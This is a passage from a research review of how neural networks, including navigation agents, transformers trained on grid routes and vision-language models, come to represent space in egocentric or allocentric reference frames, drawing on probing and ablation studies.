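Other networks are trained without world-fixed inputs or targets. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) trained a network to predict the next image as an agent moved through a virtual landscape, without giving it coordinates. The distances between the network's internal states came to reflect distances in the landscape, and individual units became active in overlapping regions, somewhat like place cells.

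Place-like tuning in these networks is weaker evidence for a coordinate frame than boundary vector tuning. Images taken close together tend to look alike, so a unit that responds to a distinctive view will often respond in one region. To respond there whichever way the agent faces, the unit must also group views that don't overlap. A network can learn this grouping by predicting its input over time, because an agent sees those views one after another as it turns around.

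How an agent moves affects what it learns. In *From movement to cognitive maps*, the London doctoral programme LIDo describes Marco Abrate's work with recurrent networks that predict the next view from the current view and signals like those from the inner ear. The networks followed paths modelled on the movements of rat pups at successive ages, and world-fixed spatial tuning developed as the movements matured. Lengthening the gap between images also makes successive views differ more, but it did not reproduce the effect, so the pattern of movement mattered and not only the amount of visual change.

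*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a more recent system in which agents explore a maze together while communicating over a limited channel. Training them to predict motion produced a grid-like code for their own location. Later training produced units that represent their partners' locations, and the paper compares these units to the hippocampal "social place cells" of animals. When the researchers narrowed the channel, the success rate fell only from 73.5% to 64.4%. Units for a partner's location resemble object vector cells in that both represent something other than the self, but a social place cell fires when the other animal is at a particular spot, regardless of where the observing animal is. Uria and colleagues did not look for object vector units in the Spatial Memory Pipeline.

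### Agents that cannot see

Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train agents without vision to reach a point in an unfamiliar building. The agents received only the goal, given as a displacement from the start, and a running estimate of their own position and heading. They followed walls and succeeded in about 95% of attempts. Their success depended on memories that reached back about 1,000 steps.

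The team then trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct a floor plan from an agent's final memory. It recovered a rough map of the space around the agent's route, without the detours that hadn't helped to reach the goal. Because the decoder was so powerful, a second experiment is more convincing. The team gave one agent's final memory to another agent starting from the same place, and the second agent took shortcuts, so the memory contained information about the layout that an agent could use.

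The sensor gives the agent's position and heading relative to its starting pose, although it is often described as a self-motion sensor. The starting position and initial heading define an origin and axes that stay fixed for the whole journey. The agents therefore didn't have to learn how to construct an allocentric frame, though they did have to learn where the walls were.

| Network | Self-motion or position input | Images | Training signal | Source of the world-fixed frame |
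|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | speed and world-fixed direction | no | x and y position | input and target |
| Banino and colleagues, path integration | forward and turning speed | no | simulated place and head direction cells | target |
| Wijmans and colleagues | position and heading from the start | no | reward for reaching the goal | input |
| Uria and colleagues | different for each module | yes | match with stored views | learned, with help from the wiring |
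| Gornet and Thomson | none | yes | next image | learned, if there is one |

### Spatial units without spatial training

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether place-like and direction-tuned units also appear in networks that never learned to navigate. If they do, we can learn little about navigation from finding them. The researchers moved a camera over a square area in a virtual laboratory, took 24 views at each of 289 points, and passed the 6,936 images through networks built for recognising objects. The networks had no memory and no information about movement. Some had learned to classify photographs, and others still had random weights.

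Linear regressions on the networks' activations could estimate the camera's position, heading and distance from the nearest edge, even when fitted on only 30% of the points and tested on the rest. They could also do this for the random networks. Many units met the usual criteria for place, head direction or border cells, often for more than one type. Removing the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitting the regressions hardly changed their accuracy, and removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect.

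In a furnished room, nearly every pose gives a different image, and a small movement changes the image only slightly. A weighted sum of thousands of random functions of the image can therefore interpolate between the sampled points, and the network needn't convert any egocentric position into an allocentric one. The regression learns which views go with which coordinates in that one room, and there is no reason to expect the same weights to work in another.

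This also reconciles the study with *Probing neural representations of scene perception in a hippocampally dependent task* (Frey, Doeller and Barry, 2023), which claims that deep networks have been relatively poor models of how the retrosplenial and parietal cortex convert between egocentric and allocentric frames.

Luo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the search for spatial cell types should end. A reviewer found the observation original and potentially important, but eLife rated the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". The removal test shows that a regression still works without the most obviously tuned units, but because the networks did not control any behaviour, it can't show what an agent or an animal would lose without them. Banino and colleagues' silencing experiment addresses that question for grid-like units in one agent.

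Untrained networks are still a necessary control. A trained network's place-like units are informative only if they are more numerous or more sharply tuned than those in the same network with random weights, if they keep working in a new room, or if the agent's behaviour depends on them. There is some evidence that the Spatial Memory Pipeline's units keep working in a new room, and the transplanted memories are evidence that the blind agents' behaviour depends on theirs.

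### Navigation by stored views

An agent may not need a coordinate frame to navigate. Muryy and colleagues analysed a 2017 agent, found no map with an origin and axes, and argue that animals could also navigate without one. In their account, each view, combined with the current goal, becomes a long list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. The agent stores these points and associates an action with each. To travel, it matches its current point with a stored one, takes the associated action, and repeats the process from the new view.

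A researcher can often decode x and y from these points, for the same reason that Luo and colleagues could decode them from random networks, but no step of the procedure uses x or y. Calling the code egocentric is also hard to justify, because although the views change when the agent turns, the list doesn't give the bearing or distance of anything.

Changing the agent's goal can help distinguish such a system from a map. A map of a building stays the same when the agent heads for a different room, but the 2017 agent's activations depended strongly on its goal. Two rooms that look identical provide another test, because an agent that only matches views would confuse them, while one that also tracks its movements could tell them apart.

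Using large environments doesn't settle whether the learned representations are egocentric or allocentric. Muryy and colleagues note that other researchers extended the 2017 approach to much bigger areas using Google Street View images, while some later agents stored their memories in an explicit coordinate frame.

The Spatial Memory Pipeline combines both ideas, since every slot pairs a view with the modules' states. To test which of the two guides the agent, a researcher could shift the turn-only module's state by 90 degrees between corrections without changing the images. If the agent relies on the world-fixed heading, its route should turn by about 90 degrees until the next correction. If it relies on matching views, the shift should make little difference.

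## How input, actions, task and symmetry decide the frame

The modules of the Spatial Memory Pipeline learned different reference frames largely because DeepMind gave them different movement signals. Two networks can also learn different frames from the same input. The most efficient code depends on the actions available to an agent and on which changes to the scene leave its best action the same.

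### Counting cases on a grid

Suppose an agent has to reach a visible goal on an empty 10 × 10 grid by moving north, south, east or west. The goal can be on any square except the agent's own, so there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 combinations of agent and goal positions. But the best move depends only on the displacement between them. If the goal is 3 squares east and 4 north, moving north or east is right wherever the agent stands. Displacements run from −9 to 9 along each axis, so there are 19 × 19 − 1 = 360 nonzero displacements. A network that keeps the displacement and discards the agent's location has 360 cases to learn instead of 9,900.

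The saving comes from a symmetry, since shifting the agent and the goal together changes both positions but not the best move. It is larger for short displacements, because "1 east" occurs in 90 places on the grid while "9 east, 9 north" occurs only once, from corner to corner.

Now let the agent move by going forward, turning left or turning right. Its heading matters, so with four headings there are 39,600 situations. Turning the whole scene, agent included, also leaves the best move unchanged, and the goal's egocentric position is enough to choose it. The conversion formula shows why. A shift of the whole scene cancels in the subtraction. If everything turns through an angle φ, the heading becomes heading + φ, and the two rotations by φ cancel:

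R(−heading − φ) · R(φ)(p_world − p_agent) = R(−heading)(p_world − p_agent)

Derstroff and colleagues prove this in general and add that if the agent's actions are world-fixed, such as "go north", the program has to use the heading to convert the network's chosen direction into a world direction, because an egocentric code alone can't select such an action. The table shows the number of cases for each code, including the heading wherever the best move depends on it.

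| What the network keeps | Moves north, south, east or west | Goes forward or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of agent and goal | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| Displacement along world-fixed axes | 360 | 1,440 |
| Egocentric displacement | 1,440 | 360 |

The cheapest code changes with the action space, although the grid and the task stay the same.

These numbers measure a possible saving. A network can interpolate between positions it has seen instead of storing each one separately, so training doesn't necessarily produce the code with the fewest cases.

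### Walls and hidden goals

If a wall with one gap separates the fifth and sixth columns, a step east is still the best move toward a goal two cells east over most of the grid. Beside the wall, however, the agent may have to walk to the gap first, so shifting the agent and the goal together no longer always preserves the best move.

Shifting the wall as well would preserve it, so an agent could describe the wall in relative terms too. But in a single room the wall never moves, so its position relative to the agent determines which square the agent is on, and the number of cases returns to 9,900. The relative code reduces that number only if similar arrangements occur in different places, as they would across many rooms.

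A fixed, unmarked goal breaks the symmetry in another way. If the goal is always on the same square, each of the other 99 squares has its own displacement to the goal, so a relative code has 99 cases, as many as a code for location. The agent also can't see the goal, so it has to work out where it is before it can know the displacement.

### Games with different rules for each side

Board games can be symmetric between the players. Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for a legal move in Othello refer only to which pieces are the player's and which are the opponent's. Swapping all the colours along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a player-relative code halves the number of cases.

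If this saving is why OthelloGPT encodes ownership, a game with different rules for each player should weaken that encoding. *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two ways a game can be asymmetric: the players may have different moves available or different objectives. White can play as Black by turning the board round and swapping the colours only in a symmetric game.

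Chawla and colleagues' Othello variants don't test the prediction, because each treats both players alike. No published probing study seems to have used an asymmetric game.

The nearest evidence comes from a program for Tablut, an old Nordic game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king while 8 defenders try to help him reach a corner. Lees and Matiisen (2026), in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, kept AlphaZero's input planes for "friendly" and "enemy" pieces and added one for the king. Their network has shared layers that feed separate outputs for the attacker and the defender, each with a choice of moves and an estimate of who is winning. This design fits the game's partial symmetry, because the two sides have different goals but their ordinary pieces all move like rooks and capture by sandwiching.

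However, this was the programmers' choice, and nobody has probed what the trunk learned. All three training set-ups that Lees and Matiisen compared had separate outputs, so we can't tell from the results whether a single output would have done worse. The two report that the network tended to forget one role while learning the other. Late in training, it won 86% of its games against earlier versions of itself as attacker but only 52% as defender, though the rules may simply favour the attacker.

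Training a transformer on random legal Tablut moves, as with OthelloGPT, would be a poor test. The two sides have different goals but move in nearly the same way, so predicting legal moves is almost a symmetric task. Better tests would use games between skilled players, or an Othello variant in which Black must capture and White may play next to any white disc.

Asymmetry removes the saving, but a network could still label pieces "mine" and "yours" and combine the labels with whose turn it is to work out every colour. If the ownership code were just as strong under asymmetry, that would suggest OthelloGPT uses it for another reason, perhaps that attention heads can find a player's own moves by looking at every second move.

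### Giving the network relative coordinates

Derstroff and colleagues tested whether a relative code helps by giving agents relative coordinates as input. Switching from absolute to relative coordinates raised their transformer agent's Atari score from 0.54 to 1.10, but raised the score of a simpler network without attention only from 0.62 to 0.77. A different network given only pixels scored 0.69, which was better than the transformer with exact absolute positions.

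The team then changed the games without retraining the agents. When they shifted everything on the screen by the same amount, the transformer with absolute coordinates lost 50% of its performance and the pixel agent 88%. The transformer with relative coordinates lost about 1%. Its loss had to be close to zero because the subtraction cancels the shift, leaving the agent's input unchanged.

A second set of changes is more informative because it altered the games themselves, for example by hiding the opponent in Pong or stopping the cars in Freeway. These changes reduced performance by 30% with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, stopping the cars should make the game easier, but the absolute agent's score fell from 31 to 8, while the relative agent's stayed at 32.

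Pong is an exception. The transformer scored 13 with relative coordinates and 18 with absolute ones. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, but the simpler network scored 18 with either input, so the missing positions can't be the whole explanation. The transformer's average was also lower with relative coordinates in Kangaroo, though a single training run accounts for that difference.

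Unlike the Atari games, the game of tag tests rotations as well as shifts. The player steers around a square arena and tries to catch one moving target among five distractors. The team measured all positions and headings relative to one chosen object, the anchor, and counted how many times the transformer caught the target in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
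| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| One of the distractors | 0.7 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

Coordinates measured from the landmark, like those measured from the player, don't change if someone shifts or turns the entire arena. Landmark coordinates hardly help, though, because the arena never moves and the landmark's frame differs from the absolute one only by a constant shift and rotation. The useful symmetry is that the player and the target can appear together anywhere inside the arena, and measuring from either one describes all those cases with the same coordinates. This would explain why measuring from the target works nearly as well as measuring from the player, even though the target's frame isn't egocentric.

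The simpler network did perform clearly better in the player's frame, with 21.6 catches against 10.3 in the target's. The symmetry argument applies equally to both frames, but an agent that steers relative to its own heading has less to compute if its input is already egocentric.

The argument is also limited because training may not find an efficient code even when one exists. In the experiments, the transformer with absolute coordinates had all the information it needed to compute relative positions, and doing so would have helped it greatly, yet it caught the target less than twice per game.

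Designers of game-playing agents had noticed the benefit earlier. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) centred the view on the agent, rotated it to match the agent's heading and cropped out everything far away. After training on five levels of a game, the agent could beat up to 90% of levels it had never seen. All three changes contributed, so the egocentric frame explains only part of the improvement.

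A reference frame that suits a network may not suit a person. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) gave agents egocentric views in a coin-collecting game because these help agents generalise. Human players in pilot tests found the egocentric view confusing, so the team gave them a view in which the room stayed still.

### One state per place, or four

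The effect of egocentric moves and views is easiest to see in a model with discrete states. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of the hippocampus that learns a graph, without coordinates, from a sequence of observations and actions. Each observation has several hidden states, called clones, and training determines which context each clone represents. Two locations that look the same can have different clones if different sequences lead to them.

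The team trained the model on the same 7 × 7 room in two ways, for 50,000 steps each. In the allocentric version, the agent moved left, right, up or down on the map and observed the colour of its square, out of nine possible colours. In the egocentric version, it moved forward or turned by 90 degrees. It observed a patch of the room 4 squares long and 3 wide that turned with the agent, which gave 117 different observations.

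Both versions learned the correct layout. The allocentric one used one clone for each place, 49 in all. The egocentric one used four for each place, one per heading, for a total of 196. A state has to predict what follows each action. "Go up" leads to the same square whatever the agent's heading, but "go forward" leads to a different square for each heading, so the egocentric version can't merge the four headings into one clone.

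The 196 states are still allocentric, since each stands for a fixed location and heading in the room. Egocentric input and egocentric moves therefore don't guarantee an egocentric code. This model had to predict observations in one room, where each wall looks different and nothing ever appears shifted or turned.

If all four sides of the room had looked alike, each combination of place and heading would have had the same past and future observations as three others, spaced a quarter-turn apart. The model would have needed only 196 / 4 = 49 states, but those states would not have distinguished one corner from another.

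Raju and colleagues found a similar confusion when they trained the model on two identical rooms joined by a corridor. Its clones became active at matching spots in both rooms. This repetition persisted when the team turned one room to face the opposite way, whereas rats' place cells stop repeating in that arrangement. Giving the model a head direction signal removed the repetition, consistent with evidence from rats that a world-fixed direction signal helps distinguish similar compartments.

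### Guidance and aiming

The clone model's only task was prediction. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2022) varied the task and the action space separately while keeping the input egocentric. The simulated agent saw a first-person colour image covering 240 degrees of a square arena whose walls had different colours. The network had no memory, so each decision depended only on the current image.

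In the guidance task, the agent started at a random place and had to reach an unmarked goal that never moved. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marked the goal, and both moved to a new place every 10 trials. The agent lost one point for each step, which encouraged short routes.

Each agent moved on a grid of hexagons. With allocentric actions, it could step in any of six world-fixed directions or turn to face any of them. With egocentric actions, it could step forward or turn 60 degrees left or right. Some agents had only one set of actions, while others had both, with four copies of each egocentric action so that the two sets were the same size.

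Agents with both allocentric and egocentric actions came to prefer allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric actions for aiming. Agents restricted to either set could still learn both tasks. In aiming, egocentric actions made learning much faster. In guidance, learning took about equally long with either set, and allocentric actions gave slightly better final performance.

To see what the network had learned, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng examined the 50 units just before the output. They mapped each unit's activity over a 25 × 25 grid of positions, once for each of six headings. For aiming, they also kept the agent at the centre and moved the cylinder. A unit had a localised field if it was active in less than half of the arena. They then sorted the units as follows:

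- A place-like unit had a field that stayed in the same location at every heading.
- An egocentric vector unit had a field at a constant distance and direction from where the agent faced.
- A head-direction-modulated unit had a localised field that changed with heading.
- A view-selective unit was active at only some headings.

Anything else counted as "other".

### Which units appeared

The network outputs Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng use these values to explain the place-like units. In guidance, the value of "go north" depends on the agent's location but not its heading, so a layer of place-like units is a simple way to provide the information needed to compute it. The same reasoning applies to the other three combinations, as the table shows.

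| Task and actions | What an action's value depends on | Units found |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, allocentric | location | place-like units |
| Guidance, egocentric | location and heading together | no place-like units, and vector units did not persist |
| Aiming, egocentric | cue's distance and egocentric bearing | mostly egocentric vector units |
| Aiming, allocentric | cue's distance and world-fixed direction | few place-like units, and far fewer vector units than with egocentric actions |

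Place-like units appeared in guidance with allocentric actions, but not in guidance with egocentric actions or in aiming with allocentric actions, so neither the task nor the action space alone determined whether they appeared. Head-direction-modulated and view-selective units appeared in all four combinations of task and action space.

Guiding an agent to a goal with egocentric actions requires units that combine location and heading. When the agent is west of the goal, "go forward" is a good action if it faces east and a bad one if it faces west. East of the goal, the opposite is true. No weighted sum of separate place and heading signals can reproduce this pattern, for the same reason that no weighted sum of owner and turn gives a disc's colour in Othello.

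Aiming with allocentric actions calls for units tuned to the cue's distance and world-fixed direction, as object vector cells are. The classification had no category for such units, so it may have given them another label. That may help explain why this combination showed few place-like or egocentric vector units.

Place-like units also took longer to develop than egocentric ones. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng think this is because the network has to learn that very different views can belong to the same location. The place fields covered the arena but clustered around the goal, as rats' place fields do in some experiments.

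Comparing the model with animals is complicated because an animal's muscles move its body relative to itself, yet rats have many place cells, often recorded while they search for scattered food with no fixed goal. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng treat the model's actions as decisions, such as "head north", which a later system would turn into movements. On that reading, the model predicts that animals that navigate by stable landmarks and plan in world-fixed directions develop more place cells than those that rely on left and right turns.

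### New starting points, fewer landmarks and added noise

Agents can learn guidance with egocentric actions, so it isn't obvious why they should favour allocentric ones when both are available. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suspected that the egocentric agents were memorising responses to particular views. They trained agents from 80% of the possible starting places and tested them from the rest, in arenas 2.75, 4 and 5.5 metres wide. The size of the arena hardly affected learning, but agents with egocentric actions did worse from the new starting places in every arena, and their disadvantage was greater in larger arenas.

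The agents had probably passed through many of the new starting places during training, because they chose 30% of their moves at random. Agents trained only on shortest paths would not have done so. Because the goal never moved, the results also don't show whether an agent was seeking the location itself or a proxy, such as a patch of wall that was always near it.

For aiming, the team tested agents on new cue positions while removing landmarks, first the walls and then the point lights. Learning and generalisation both fell sharply with allocentric actions, but with egocentric actions learning was unaffected and generalisation improved. The drop with allocentric actions is almost unavoidable, because without landmarks a red cylinder straight ahead looks much the same whichever way the agent faces. The image therefore barely indicates whether to go north or south, although going forward is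 right in every case.

Dropout gave further evidence that place-like units are associated with general solutions. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, which discourages a network from relying on any one of them. In the guidance task, the number of place-like units rose with the share switched off, up to 50%. Learning became unstable above that level. In the aiming task, dropout didn't change the proportion of vector units, perhaps because it was already high.

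Finally, the team added random noise to chosen units and counted how often the agent still reached the goal. In guidance with allocentric actions, noise in place-like units reduced performance the most, whether the team disturbed one unit at a time or all of them together. In aiming, noise in a single unit of any type ruined performance. The test therefore supports a special role for place-like units in guidance, but not for vector units in aiming.

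### Judging a view and acting on it

In the guidance and aiming tasks, the input was always egocentric. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) varied both the input and the actions. Its task imitates an experiment with chimpanzees. The learner is a subordinate agent that gains 1,000 points for taking food that a dominant agent cannot see, and loses 1,000 for taking food that the dominant agent can see. The dominant agent does not move. The learner sees a grid drawn either from a fixed overhead view or relative to its own position and heading.

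The team first trained networks only to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food, without having to move. Networks using the allocentric format exceeded 90% accuracy after 4 passes through the training data, while those using the egocentric format had reached only about 83% after 20.

The number of possible inputs in each format suggests why. The dominant agent and the food both appear within the same 5 × 5 area, and the dominant agent faces one of four ways, so there are 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements that affect the answer, while the learner's own position does not. In the allocentric format, each arrangement always appears in the same part of the input. In the egocentric format, it shifts with the learner's starting row. The 11 possible rows raise the number of different inputs to 26,400, so the egocentric code here adds irrelevant variation instead of removing it.

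The result reversed when the agents had to fetch the food and learn from reward. Of the four combinations of input and actions, only egocentric input with egocentric actions led to efficient learning. These agents took the food in 93% of the cases where they should have, and left it in 99% of the cases where they should have. With allocentric input and allocentric actions, the figures were 78% and 96%.

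Agents could do much worse when their input and actions used different frames. According to the published version of *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agents with egocentric input and allocentric actions took the food in only 33% of the cases where they should have. When food is straight ahead, "go forward" is always right, but choosing between "go north" and "go east" requires knowing the agent's heading, which the egocentric input left out. The agents always started facing east and had some memory, so they could in principle have tracked their heading, but evidently didn't learn to do it well.

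The food was always in view at the start, which favours an egocentric code. An allocentric map would have been more useful if the goal had been behind a wall or in another room. Some of the failing agents still had the information the task depends on, which is whether the dominant agent saw the food. A linear probe could reliably decode this from three of the four kinds of agent, although only one kind had learned to act on it efficiently.

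## Maps and viewpoints in transformers trained on routes, text and images

The wording of a route can supply a reference frame, just as an agent's sensors can. "Go north" names a world-fixed direction, while the direction of "turn left" depends on which way the traveler is facing. This matters for interpreting maps found inside language models, because the axes of a map may have come directly from the wording the model was given.

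### Random walks and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, on routes through a 4 × 4 grid. Each route was a line of text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", in which the two-letter words name squares. The team drew new names for every route, so the model couldn't memorise where a name belonged.

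One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A linear probe for the x and y coordinates of the walk's current square had an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and 0.93 in layer 8. The probe's directions for x and y were almost at right angles, so the model stores the two coordinates nearly independently.

The team then tested at which layer the model stops needing the list of moves. They used routes that form a loop, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which the next name must be "aa". Before a chosen layer, they set the activations at every direction word except the last to zero. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the model nearly always failed when they did this in the early layers, but always succeeded when they did this from layer 8 on. By then, it had moved the information it needed from the direction words to other tokens.

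Two other models received a walk through a grid and had to write the shortest route between two squares. When Baumgartner and colleagues removed the direction words from these models, accuracy recovered gradually over the 12 layers. They conclude that the models keep adding up moves and never form a self-sufficient map.

The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk model had to output one square, while the others had to output a whole route. The shortest-path models also received no training on predicting the walk itself, so their training did less to encourage tracking position at every step. Still, their performance on larger grids suggests a narrower method. The random-walk model predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on 5 × 5 grids, whereas the model trained only on walks that visit every square once completed 3.6% of straight routes across a grid of that size.

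### Available moves in the last layers

In layers 11 and 12 of the random-walk model, the coordinates are replaced by nine clusters of squares, one for each set of available moves. Each of the four corners has its own cluster, the other two squares along each edge share one, and the four central squares share another, which accounts for all 16 squares.

The model's task explains this. A direction word follows each square's name, and in a random walk it can be any legal direction. The two middle squares of the north edge both allow east, west and south, so distinguishing them would not help the model predict the next direction.

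These groups still depend on the world's axes. A square on the north edge and one on the east edge each have three open sides, but the model puts them in different groups because the blocked direction has a different name. If the moves were "forward", "left" and "right", an agent facing either edge would have the same moves available, and the model might group the two situations together.

### Where the axes came from

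Baumgartner and colleagues describe the random-walk model as building an allocentric map from "simple egocentric updates", much as mammals turn self-motion into a position. But its updates were not egocentric. EAST means the same displacement whichever way the traveller was going before, so the position relative to the start is a matter of counting:

x = number of EASTs − number of WESTs

y = number of NORTHs − number of SOUTHs

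No heading or rotation enters into it. The axes came with the input, as they did for Cueva and Wei's recurrent network.

In another experiment that supports this reading, the team took the output of layer 1 at a direction word in one route and transplanted it into a second route. In 97.4% of trials, the model then predicted the square in the transplanted direction from the current location in the second route. The transplanted vector works like the instruction "one step east", which is centred on the traveller but uses world-fixed axes.

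The model does seem to have learned where the grid's edges are. After two or three steps it always chose a legal move, and it strongly favored reversing the last one, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30. We would expect this pattern if the model had to infer its position on the grid from the walk, because a walk reveals the edges only gradually.

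### Learning a new grid from a record of moves

World-fixed moves also shaped the representations in a transformer that learns to find rewards. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer model on many small environments. In each one, the model receives a record of exploratory moves and any resulting rewards, followed by its current location, and must choose the best action. It adapts to a new environment from this record alone, with its weights fixed.

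A vector of 10 numbers identified each square in a 5 × 5 grid, and every grid used new vectors. By layer 2, a linear decoder recovered the x and y coordinates of the current square with a total error of less than one square. The decoder worked on grids it had not been fitted to, so the model represents different grids in one shared coordinate frame.

Fang and Rajan could also decode the angle from the current square to the reward. When they blocked layer 2 from attending to records near either location, the model chose worse actions, whereas the same block in layers 1 and 3 had little effect. They infer that layer 2 compares the two positions. In over 60% of test runs, the model took a shorter route than the one in its record, compared with 2% for random choices.

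The decoded angle belongs to the intermediate frame of "3 east and 4 north of me", which gave the fewest cases for an agent that moves in fixed world directions. It is not an egocentric bearing, because the agent has no heading.

The model handled branching mazes without anything like a compass direction, in which it could stay, go back towards the root or take one of two branches. The evidence suggests that it marked the recorded moves on the path between the root and the reward, followed them if its current location was on that path, and otherwise went back towards the root.

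### Routes made of turns

Replacing compass words with "forward", "left" and "right" would test whether the model can convert between frames, because counting the words would no longer be enough to find the final position. "Forward, left, forward" ends one square ahead of the start and one to its left, while "left, forward, forward" uses the same words but ends two squares to the left. The model would have to track its heading and use it to interpret each "forward".

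Such a text doesn't indicate which way is north, so a position probe would have to use axes defined by the starting heading. Training the probe at one heading and testing it at the others would then show whether the model's map is fixed to the world.

No study seems to have trained a transformer on routes of this kind and probed it. The closest work, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), tests existing models on texts in which someone turns on the spot two to five times and sees an object in each direction. The model must name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person has not faced that way before. Gemini 3 Flash got 76% right when it answered immediately and 86% when it could reason first. Qwen3-VL-32B got 97% with reasoning, and people got 100%.

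The team fitted linear probes to the activations after each turn. The probes recovered the turn's direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but the text had just stated both. They were less accurate for the resulting heading. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy for heading rose through roughly the first 20 layers and fell in the last eight.

The heading scores need a baseline, because the heading immediately after the first turn depends only on that turn. If all the angles were equally common and the probe's data included every turn, a classifier that used only the latest turn would be right about half the time.

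Yang and colleagues also replaced the activations of individual attention heads with those from a text in which the last turn went the other way. The heads that affected the answer most were in the last eight layers, where the model chooses among the objects mentioned. This shows where the model chooses an object, but not whether the choice depends on the heading that the probes found. They did not probe for the objects' egocentric bearings, so the model might also be updating those.

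Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, gave models a list of coordinates and asked them to describe the route in words. In the allocentric version, "forward" always meant increasing y, while in the egocentric version the directions turned with the traveller. Qwen2.5-72B described every route correctly in the allocentric version but only 47% in the egocentric one, and GPT-4o scored 89% and 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the newest model tested, scored 100% on both. The larger models that failed often worked out the new heading after a turn but went back to the fixed axes at the next step.

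### The camera's viewpoint as a default

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tend to make the opposite error, answering from the camera's viewpoint. In both cases the wrong answers follow the input's reference frame, since the text gave grid coordinates and an image shows the scene from the camera's position. Input format can matter even when all the input is text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes given as lists of connections but 34% of those drawn with text characters.

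*Allocentric Perceiver* compares questions about the camera's view with questions about the view of a person or object in the picture.

| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Person's or object's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 46.1% |
| Random guessing | 34.9% | 34.0% |

On a two-choice task about an object's own left side, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 38% of the time. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often used the camera's left instead. Removing the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 14.8 percentage points on a set of questions about the camera's viewpoint but slightly improved its answers about other viewpoints.

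The method raised GPT-4o's average for other viewpoints to 50.8% by explicitly converting coordinates. That is still low, but the conversion relies on separate programs to estimate depth and direction from the image, and errors in those estimates affect the answer.

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 models an image of a card printed with characters such as "81", with a toy monkey behind it, and asked what the monkey sees on the card. Only 9% of answers matched the answer key, while 76% repeated the characters as seen from the camera. On a control task, 24 of the models recognised that the monkey's view was different in an average of 90% of their answers.

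The answer key is questionable. It turns the characters upside down, so that "pond" becomes "puod", which is what someone across a table would see on a card lying flat. The card in the pictures stands upright, so from behind it the monkey would see a blank back, or mirror writing if the card were transparent. The 76% therefore doesn't reliably measure how often models ignore another viewpoint.

Ordinary language adds another ambiguity, since a plant "right of the sofa" may be on the viewer's right or the sofa's own right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, asked five models questions that did not specify a reference frame, and 95% to 100% of the answers did not state one. The team also had a simulated robot search for objects using either Qwen2.5-VL or a version fine-tuned to describe both frames. The table shows the number of successes in 10 attempts.

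| Reference object | Frame unstated, original model | Frame unstated, fine-tuned model | "From your perspective", original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa facing the robot | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Chair facing the robot | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 10 | 5 | 8 |

When the frame was unstated, only the object's own right or left counted as correct. The original model succeeded with the wheelchair because the wheelchair's right was also the robot's right. It failed with the sofa because it used the camera's frame, as many people would. The last column shows that these failures don't mean it couldn't find the plant.

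### Maps that models write on request

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, tested stronger models on a task that requires both frames. A model explores three connected rooms containing 12 objects by turning, looking and going to objects it can see. It receives either short descriptions, such as "chair is front-left and near", or rendered images. It then answers nine kinds of question, some about what is visible from a given place and others about the layout. The team also asked the model to write a map as it explored, using its starting position and heading to set the origin and axes.

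| Explorer | Questions, text | Map, text | Questions, images | Map, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 80.0% | 46.0% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5% | 81.4% | 57.3% | 52.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | not given | 29.6% | not given |
| Three people | 86.7% | not given | 96.4% | not given |

Part of the gap comes from how the models explore. When GPT-5.2 received a scripted explorer's observations instead of choosing its own moves, its score rose to 90.4% with text and 57.1% with images.

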